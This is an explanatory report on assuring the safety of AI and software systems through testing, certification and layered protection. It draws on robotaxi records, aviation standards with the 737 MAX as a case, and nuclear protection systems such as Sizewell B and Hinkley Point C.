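Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully they built it or how well an earlier version performed. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results, but an optimistic developer could choose a prior belief that guarantees a good answer. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this problem. Engineers state one limited belief, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with it.

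Suppose engineers believe, with probability θ, that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. They want to show that it is no higher than a looser limit b. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if they are right and only just above b if they are wrong, because a rate just above the limit is the hardest violation to detect. After n trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

P(rate ≤ b) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

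For driverless cars, let b be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be one-tenth of that. The prior belief has a large effect on how many miles without a death the developer needs:

| Prior belief that the goal is met | Miles needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

With a prior of 50%, the method needs slightly more miles than the 3/p rule. With a prior of 95%, the developer has already assumed the conclusion, and no testing is needed to meet the requirement. The method is most useful between these extremes, when engineers have strong evidence from elsewhere but not enough to do without a test. Even with a 90% prior and a goal ten times stricter than the limit, showing that a system meets aviation's strictest target of one failure in a billion hours takes about 830 million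 hours, which is still impractical.

The prior can also be wrong. In August 2025, 100 million miles of driving could have supported confidence that Waymo's next release would handle school buses as well as the last one. Engineers should therefore reduce the prior after an update, but there is no formula for how much.

### Scenario tests and simulation

Testers can save a great deal of driving by staging rare situations. Suppose a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000 and wrongly passes it 1% of the time. This failure would happen on one trip in a million, so testers would need about three million ordinary trips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they staged the encounter instead, they would need about 300 attempts.

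The attempts have to vary in ways that could affect the result. The Atlanta car came from a side street, while the Austin car was facing the bus from the opposite direction. Testers would learn little about one encounter by repeating the other 300 times.

Scenario tests give a failure rate for each situation. To estimate the overall rate, testers also need to know how often each situation occurs:

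P(failure) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wᵤfᵤ

Here each w is a situation's share of trips and each f is the failure rate in that situation. The last term, with the subscript u, covers all unlisted situations. If these make up 0.1% of trips and testers know nothing about how the car handles them, scenario tests cannot show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Measuring the tests' coverage of a written domain, as described earlier, does not solve this, because it includes only conditions that someone wrote down.

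Simulation makes both kinds of test cheaper. A developer can run millions of virtual trips overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage. But a simulated success counts only if the real system would also have succeeded:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the real system fails and the simulated one does not

The second term depends on how good the simulator is, and engineers have to measure it by comparing simulated trials with real ones. To show by comparison alone that this term is below p, they need about 3/p real trials, as many as they would have needed without the simulator. They need fewer if they have other reasons to trust the simulator, such as well-understood physics. Those reasons are strong for how a car brakes on a dry road, but weaker for how a pedestrian behaves or how low sunlight affects a camera.

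Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. If a simulated car drives past a school bus, engineers can check on a test track whether a real one does too. They can also quickly replay every recorded encounter with a school bus on each new release, which addresses the problem of updates. However, other vehicles that follow their recorded paths in a replay do not react when the new software behaves differently. A simulator can also leave out an important part of the system. One built on the assumption that remote staff always answer correctly could not have reproduced the failure in Austin on 12 January.

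### Staged release

Developers can also release a system to a few users or places, watch what happens and expand if the results are good. Lohn lists this as a standard way to gain confidence in a system, but says it suits driverless cars better than nuclear power plants, where a single failure could do enormous damage. The US armed forces do something similar when they give a weapon an initial operating capability before full deployment.

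The least disruptive stage is silent mode, in which the system runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. The Boston-area hospitals ran the new sepsis model this way during the period covered by Tuttle and colleagues' data, so its false alerts disturbed no one. But silent mode cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. It may also be impractical when people already depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed the alerts for patient care.

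A rare failure can easily go unnoticed in a small release. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to its August software came within 50 days. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. If Waymo had kept the new software on 1% of its cars, it could have expected about one citation every 60 weeks, or one every six weeks with 10% of its cars. Waymo also monitors its cars for incidents that do not lead to citations, so it would probably have noticed the problem sooner. Even so, the first incident it has linked to the fault was on 22 September, after the software had reached much of the fleet.

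The timing and size of a release also affect what it can reveal. A trial in July, when most schools are closed, would have involved few school buses. A trial with 20 cars could not have shown how hundreds would overload Waymo's remote staff during a power cut. Staged release exposes people, including pedestrians and schoolchildren who never agreed to take part, to the remaining faults.

Developers can narrow a system's operating domain to exclude conditions in which their earlier evidence turns out to be inadequate, as Waymo did in two recalls. In 2026 it recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The recall notice, *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. In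 a separate recall over construction zones, NHTSA says the company restricted driving on freeways in the meantime.

### The robotaxi safety record

Years of gradual expansion have given Waymo the largest published safety record of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its latest analysis, which covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers on surface streets would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The figures count every crash involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault.

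Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Chance alone could move a count of 185 by about 27 either way, so it cannot explain the difference.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The driverless cars had 64 such crashes, compared with about 200 expected for human drivers. Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers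 in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study could not calculate rates for other companies because mileage data were available only for Waymo (Carrier Management, 2026).

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer ordinary crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate. The evidence about deaths is much weaker, because the total is still slightly short of 275 million miles, and even that distance would be enough only if no one had died and the software had not changed. Crash rates also do not reflect the school-bus violations that led to the 2025 recall, because none of them ended in a collision. To judge that risk, regulators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many of those they passed.

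## How aviation certifies software and machine learning

Testing alone cannot show that software meets aviation's strictest target of one failure in a billion flight hours. Certification authorities therefore judge critical software largely by how its developers specified, built and checked it, and they demand more evidence of that work where a failure would do more harm.

### From hazard to assurance level

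Two industry guidelines set out the method: ARP4754, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. It has four steps:

1. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. Aviation calls each such case a failure condition, which corresponds to a hazard in other fields.
2. They classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect.
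3. The class determines a target, which is the highest acceptable average rate per flight hour.
4. The class also determines a development assurance level, from A to E. Developers must meet the objectives for that level, which for software are in a standard called DO-178C.

| Severity | Typical effect | Target rate per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
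|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload, or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 | 0 |

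The target rate and the assurance level address different causes of failure. Ganesh Pai, who works at a NASA research centre, explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers have applied the rates only to hardware, and that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The assurance level is meant to prevent systematic faults, which a second copy of the same program would share.

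ARP4754 sometimes lets developers apply less rigor to one part of a system when another part is designed independently. If a catastrophic failure requires both parts to go wrong together, one can be at level A and the other as low as level C.

### What the objectives require

Under DO-178C, developers plan their work and write high-level requirements. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

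Test coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take a program that sounds an alert if a no-entry sign is in view and the aircraft is moving, or if the crew presses a test button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

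| Test | Sign in view | Aircraft moving | Button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Alert |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No alert |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No alert |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Alert |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the sign, tests 1 and 3 only in the movement, and tests 3 and 4 only in the button. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" between the first two conditions, test 1 would still pass and run the line that sounds the alert, but test 2 would expose the mistake. For a decision with ten conditions, as few as 11 tests can meet the requirement, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

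Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it has 25 more that require someone other than the author to verify the work. These independent checks account for much of the extra cost at the top levels.

No calculation connects the 71 objectives to a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers assume that disciplined work removes enough faults, and the best evidence for this is the safety record of airliners. That record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and backup systems, so it supports the whole approach more than any one objective. Meeting the objectives mainly shows that software matches its requirements, which offers little protection if someone misjudged the hazard.

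### The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard rated too low

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old airliner, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped the g-force condition. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and could do so repeatedly if the angle reading stayed high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

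In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Indonesia's accident investigators noted that this rating meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. That rate meets the target for a major condition but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one. The rate would not matter for a catastrophic condition, because the rules for airliners do not allow any single failure to cause one.

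The assumption about pilots was also poorly tested. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause it to move. A real fault also shook the pilot's control column and set off warnings about conflicting speed and altitude readings, so the crew faced several apparent problems at once. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

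On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading, killing 157. Regulators grounded the aircraft type worldwide. The corrected MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and can no longer overpower the pilot's control column.

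MCAS did what its requirements specified, so stricter checks of the code against those requirements would not have prevented the crashes. The severity rating depended on how far the software could move the stabiliser, what could trigger it and how fast pilots would react. Boeing changed the range of movement and the triggers, and had evidence against its assumption about pilot reactions, but the rating stayed at major. An engineer who gives a function more authority has to return to the first step of the method and reassess the hazard.

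### What machine learning breaks

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an aviation standard for machine learning. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft, the committee lists three assumptions behind current standards that machine learning violates:

- Engineers build from knowledge, which they express as requirements and models. A learned model comes from data.
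- People design the software for other people, who can follow and audit it. The design of a learned model is too complex for a person to understand directly.
- Each piece of source code traces back to a functional requirement. No individual number inside a neural network corresponds to a requirement.

Code coverage is also almost useless for testing a neural network. The program that runs the network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of stored numbers that those loops read. Processing one test image can execute every statement, so even a network that has learned nothing could reach full statement coverage.

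DO-178C still works for the program itself, since developers can check that the loops multiply and add correctly, but it provides no way to show that the stored numbers are right. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly says that conventional techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that such explanations do not readily extend to AI.

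### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's response is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to components that developers train on data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code on the left and up through the matching tests on the right. Learning assurance uses a W. In the first V, developers design, train and verify the model. In the second, they install it on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The work proceeds in six steps:

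1. **Requirements.** Developers derive the model's requirements from those of the system, including its operational design domain and how accurate it has to be.
2. **Data management.** They collect data that represents that domain, label it, check its quality and record where it came from. They keep the data for training, for tuning and for the final test separate, because a model can do well on images it has already seen without having learned anything general.
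3. **Training.** They choose a type of model and a training method, train the model, and record the settings so that others can review or repeat the work.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They measure its performance on the test data. They also check whether it generalises, meaning that it does about as well on new data as on the training data, and whether it is robust, meaning that small disturbances such as image noise do not change its answers much.
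5. **Implementation.** They write an exact description of the trained model and convert it into software for the aircraft.
6. **Verification of the installed model.** They show that it still has the properties they established in the fourth step.

After release, operators monitor the model in service. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that its proposed rules do not permit a model to keep learning during operation in certified environments. Developers instead train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled change process.

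The data steps replace much of what requirements and code reviews do for conventional software, but they are harder to judge. A reviewer can spot a wrong requirement by reading it, but could not tell that a set of a million images lacks landings into a low sun unless the written domain description includes the sun's direction. Learning assurance therefore depends on the quality of the domain description in the first step, much as DO-178C depends on the hazard assessment.

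### Showing that the installed model matches the trained one

Developers usually train a model on powerful computers, with software that aircraft don't carry. An aircraft's computer may store numbers less precisely, use different approximations or add numbers in a different order. The order can change the result because computers round. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds 100.4 to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

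*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that an installed model behaves closely enough to the trained one. Developers leave a margin when they verify the trained model, then show that the installed model's answers differ from the trained model's by less than that margin. This takes less work than repeating every test on the aircraft's computer, or reconstructing the training software in full and copying its arithmetic exactly.

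Suppose the landing aid described earlier must estimate the angle of descent to within 0.5° on every test image, and the trained model's worst error is 0.4°. The installed model may then differ from the trained one by up to 0.1°, because

error of installed model ≤ error of trained model + difference between the models ≤ 0.4° + 0.1° = 0.5°

If the trained model's worst error were already 0.5°, there would be no reserve for further error, and the safest course would be to reproduce its answers exactly. A model that picks the category with the highest score will make the same choice if that score leads the second-highest by more than twice the largest amount by which any score changes.

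Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for the model description. The first uses ordinary mathematical formulas. The second adds the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it. The third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth specifies the hardware and its rounding, so that the installed model's answers match exactly. Each further level reduces the difference between the described model and the installed one but takes more work. In their tests on industrial models, installed versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

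Some measures need more reserve than others, and one of the paper's formulas seems to give too little. For mean squared error, Valot and colleagues calculate the reserve from the largest difference between the trained and installed models and the trained model's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose a trained model is 1 too high on one input and 1 too low on another. Its average error is zero and its mean squared error is 1. If the installed model is 0.1 further from the correct value on each input, the mean squared error rises to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Using the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, would give a reserve of 0.21, which is enough.

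The comparison also covers only the inputs the developers try. It can show that installation did not worsen the model's performance on the test set, but if the trained model fails in glare, an exact copy will too.

### From a safety target to a model's error rate

Developers still need to know how accurate the model has to be. Pai works this out for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera at the front of the aircraft films the scene, and a neural network checks each image for the sign.

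At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, the system has about 1.2 seconds to make a decision, which it bases on 12 images. It looks for signs from 85 metres away, but the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds that a pilot needs to react and about 20 metres more while braking. That leaves about 19 metres for the decision.

A missing or false alert counts as minor because the pilot is supposed to watch for signs anyway. The target for the whole alert function is therefore one failure in 1,000 flight hours. Earlier researchers had used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, to divide this target among the parts. They allowed the sign detector 4 misses in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average, so the detector may miss 2 signs in 10,000.

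Pai corrects one mistake in that earlier analysis, which treated a missing alert as if the alert system had stopped working. A network can overlook a sign while every part is working normally, so Pai lists this case separately in the fault tree.

The detector confirms a sign if it finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses a sign if it fails on 7 or more. If it fails on each image with probability m, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

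P(sign missed) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which brings the result down to about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that fails on one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

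That depends on the images being independent, and consecutive images of the same sign are not. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images, and the network fails on 9% of images of the other signs. Its overall failure rate per image is 9.9%, which meets the requirement. But it misses at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that assuming independence serves only to set the requirements. Testers must then verify the system on real sequences of images. This is a fair answer, but it means that most of the assurance has to come from the sequences. By the 3/p rule, showing that the system misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss. Pai's own sample size calculation, which is for single images, gives at least 26,393 independent images.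 Both numbers are achievable because the failure condition is only minor.

Pai's method departs from tradition by giving software a failure rate. SAE International and EUROCAE hold that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and error acceptance. In practice the two views are similar, since a model would count as correct if it met its required error rate.

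### Where the present limits lie

European regulators grade AI systems on two separate scales. The assurance level, from A to E, reflects how much harm a failure could do. The AI level reflects how much the system does without a person. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the AI levels as follows:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without any link to a decision.
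- Level 1 systems assist people, for example by supporting a pilot's decision.
- Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions themselves under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

The documents now in use or in preparation stop well short of the top of either scale, with one exception:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Scope |
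|---|---|---|
| EASA's *Concept Paper*, Issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | AI Levels 1 and 2; failure conditions no worse than major |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, the joint industry standard | Draft | Supervised models that do not learn in service, up to assurance level C |
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed rules for AI | Comments closed; EASA's responses pending | AI Levels 1 and 2; limited criticality; no learning in service |
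| EASA's *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |

According to Valot and colleagues, both Issue 2 and the draft standard are limited to major and minor conditions. Supervised models learn from examples paired with correct answers. The standard leaves several methods to later work, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and logic.

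The standard is running late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The working group plans an analysis by June 2027 of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning.

Even if machine learning is limited to level C, it could still contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The ARP4754 rule on independent designs would allow this if an independent conventional part at level A could also prevent the failure. The safety net for collision avoidance would not qualify, because it only corrects known errors and the aircraft relies on the network the rest of the time. A conventional monitor that can take over completely comes closer to meeting the rule.

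The ceiling also gives developers a reason to narrow the operating domain. A wrong reading from a landing aid could be catastrophic in fog, but on a clear day the pilot can see the runway and notice the mistake. The severity rating then depends on the pilot, as it did for MCAS. If pilots come to trust the aid and look outside less, the rating becomes too low even though the software has not changed.

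### EASA's proposed rules and the response

EASA wrote NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* links it to the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA intends it to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded in September.

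In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper* for ten weeks of comments. It considers operations in which the person responsible is remote or absent. It is draft guidance, so it does not raise the limits in the proposed rules.

In the meantime, EASA can deal with individual designs through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a particular product. EASA said in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects this way.

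Pilots' representatives want firmer limits. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses and wants regulators to certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system. It also warned that AI may invent answers at the limits of its design domain without alerting the user. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, January 2026) reports on a joint position paper in which the ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argue for keeping human authority.

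The ECA's demand for equal standards is reasonable if it means equal safety. Taken literally, it would mean applying DO-178C to a neural network, where code coverage proves almost nothing. The ECA's insistence on human decisions would rule out much of AI Level 2, which the proposal includes. Keeping a pilot in charge also offers less protection than it seems to, because people were supposed to correct the automation in both the MAX crashes and the Autopilot crashes. EASA accepts this point, and told the Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

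Companies that train pilots were more favourable. The regulatory team at CAE, which makes flight simulators, described the proposal as a way to ensure that AI meets safety expectations by design without prescribing the technology. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised schools to concentrate on AI Level 1 for now. He said EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or any system without human override before 2050. If that is right, the rules for Level 2 will be in place years before any Level 2 system is approved.

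### The FAA's approach

The FAA has chosen to work within its existing rules as far as possible. These already require any aircraft system, whether or not it uses machine learning, to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. However, there is no accepted way to show that a learned system complies. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page on the agency's machine-learning work, says that demonstrating compliance cannot rely on traditional design assurance.

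The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in use, and calls for separate methods for the two. It favours starting with low-risk applications and using the experience to develop methods for riskier ones. This approach resembles the European ceiling at level C, although the FAA presents it as a principle rather than a rule about particular levels.

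In its roadmap, the FAA also tells developers to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a person, because a "copilot" that seems human can make it unclear who is responsible and lead pilots to expect it to fail in the ways a human would. The system's designer remains responsible for its performance.

US researchers are already looking beyond level C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) examines a system at the highest assurance level, using an approach called Overarching Properties. Developers argue that the system has three properties: its specification captures what people need, the system meets that specification in foreseeable conditions, and anything in it that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. This approach suits machine learning better than code coverage does, but reviewers have to judge the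 quality of an argument instead of checking off a fixed list of objectives. The argument still needs evidence that a neural network will almost never fail. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another US report, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

The FAA and EASA are trying to keep their methods aligned. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that their leaders will hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight-deck automation. The FAA also uses AI itself. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that House Democrats had asked the agency for details of the safety testing, staff training and oversight behind an AI system called SMART.

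## How nuclear safety uses layered protection and independent evidence

Nuclear regulators, like aviation authorities, require more than testing. They require several layers of protection, so that a serious accident happens only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. In the UK, regulators also want people outside the development team to check the evidence for each computer-based layer.

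In a water-cooled reactor, control systems correct small departures from normal operation. If these systems fail, a protection system shuts the reactor down, and emergency cooling removes the remaining heat. A containment building holds in radioactive material that escapes from the reactor, and evacuation plans protect people nearby.

The layers help only if they fail for different reasons. At Chernobyl, the control rods were also the emergency shutdown system, so raising too many of them weakened two layers at once.

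### Redundancy and diversity

Redundancy means having several copies of a component, while diversity means doing the same job in different ways. Sizewell B, a reactor on the English coast, uses both. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes two diverse protection systems, each with four redundant channels. Each system acts when at least two of its channels detect a dangerous condition.

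Suppose each channel misses one dangerous condition in 100, and the misses are independent. The system fails only if at least three channels miss the same condition, which has a probability of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Voting also prevents needless shutdowns. If each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a system that obeyed any single channel would have a 3.9% chance of shutting down wrongly. Requiring two channels to agree reduces this to 0.06%.

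These figures are reasonable for worn-out sensors and wiring, but not for copies of one program, which share its faults. A shared fault can stop all the channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and adding a fifth copy would not prevent it.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats diversity as the software equivalent of redundancy. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), defines diversity as covering the programming language, the support software, the design and all the staff involved. If two systems have any of these in common, inspectors should give less credit for having both.

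### Why two protections can fail together

Two independent protections that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together about once in a million, like the two pumps described earlier. Suppose instead that a share β of each protection's failures has a cause that disables both, such as a mistake in the specification. If p is the failure rate of each protection,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

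| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

If one failure in ten has a common cause, the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Improving each protection separately barely helps, because eliminating all the independent failures would only reduce the total from 101 to 100 per million.

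Protections can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some situations are hard for any design. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and two separately written programs each fail on 10% of the difficult demands and no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Both fail on 1% of difficult demands, so the pair fails once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, cite experiments and theory showing that different programs do tend to fail on similar inputs.

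Engineers sometimes multiply two cautious failure rates and hope that the caution makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, replace this hope with a number, which is the assessor's confidence that the systems fail together no more often than independent ones would. In a simplified version of their approach, an assessor is 99% confident of this for two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands. The worst alternative, with a probability of 1%, is that they always fail together:

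0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

Even 99% confidence therefore supports a claim of only about 11 joint failures per million demands.

### Models with shared data or a shared supplier

The same arithmetic applies to machine learning. Suppose engineers back up the landing aid described earlier with a second neural network of a different design. If they train both networks on the same photographs, and none shows a landing into a low sun, both may fail in glare despite their different designs.

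A shared supplier creates a similar dependence. If a company uses one copy of a general-purpose model to write answers and another to check them, the checker may accept mistakes it would have made itself. An update from the supplier can also change both copies on the same day.

Testers can estimate how much the two models' failures depend on each other by running both models on the same cases. If each model fails on 100 of 100,000 cases, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1 if the failures are independent. Ten joint failures would mean the pair fails once in 10,000 cases. The estimate is useful only if the cases include conditions that are hard for both models.

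ONR warns inspectors about combining several weak computer-based systems to claim a large reduction in risk. Unless the systems undergo the full scrutiny it requires of safety systems, ONR expects the claim for all of them together to be no better than about one failure in ten demands. Under this rule, three software filters that each let through one dangerous request in ten would together get about as much credit as one filter, even though the combination might appear to let through only one in 1,000.

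### The UK's two-part approach

ONR requires two kinds of evidence for a computer-based safety system. It calls them production excellence and independent confidence building.

Production excellence concerns the developers' own work. They have to follow current standards, run a quality management system and test every function. Even here, the people who validate the finished system must not be those who specified or designed it.

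Independent confidence building starts after the developers have finished their work, including any measures to compensate for weaknesses in their process. A team independent of the supplier checks the final software, how the developers produced it and how they tested it. Where reasonably practicable, this team should use different methods from the developers. Evidence needs diversity as much as equipment does, because a defect in a shared analysis tool could hide the same fault from both teams.

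One common method is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. For Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, the engineering firm Atkins took on this analysis using a tool called MALPAS. According to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*, assessors had already used MALPAS on Sizewell B. Power Technology reports that the operator must complete the assessment before loading fuel. Testing is another large part of the evidence. ONR (2024) inspected tests of the Hinkley Point C protection system in Germany, where its supplier had a test facility.

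The independent team's findings are also evidence about the developers. If the team finds many faults, correcting them is not enough, because the process that produced them may have produced others. ONR expects the operator to re-examine that whole process and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.

When one kind of evidence is strong, ONR may ask for less of the other, but both must be sound. However strong the evidence, ONR considers that no one can currently justify claiming a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system.

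### Sizewell B and the 46,000 tests

Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, describes a plan for Sizewell B in which a computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers would protect against the more likely ones. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the combined target as one failure in ten million demands. This was typically reached by multiplying a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary. The argument for multiplying the two rates relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which could not share a software fault with the primary.

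The software was still controversial. In 1991, a minister confirmed in Hansard's *Sizewell B* that nuclear inspectors would not allow the operator, Nuclear Electric, to use it without an acceptable safety case. The inspectors wanted excellent production, an independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported that a British Computer Society task force thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines and suggested upgrading the secondary system. A Nuclear Electric manager replied that the overall safety case did not depend on perfect software.

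That reply was strongest for faults that both systems covered. Only the primary system covered rarer faults, so the plant's safety against them depended partly on how rare they were. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, the two coincide about once in 10 million years.

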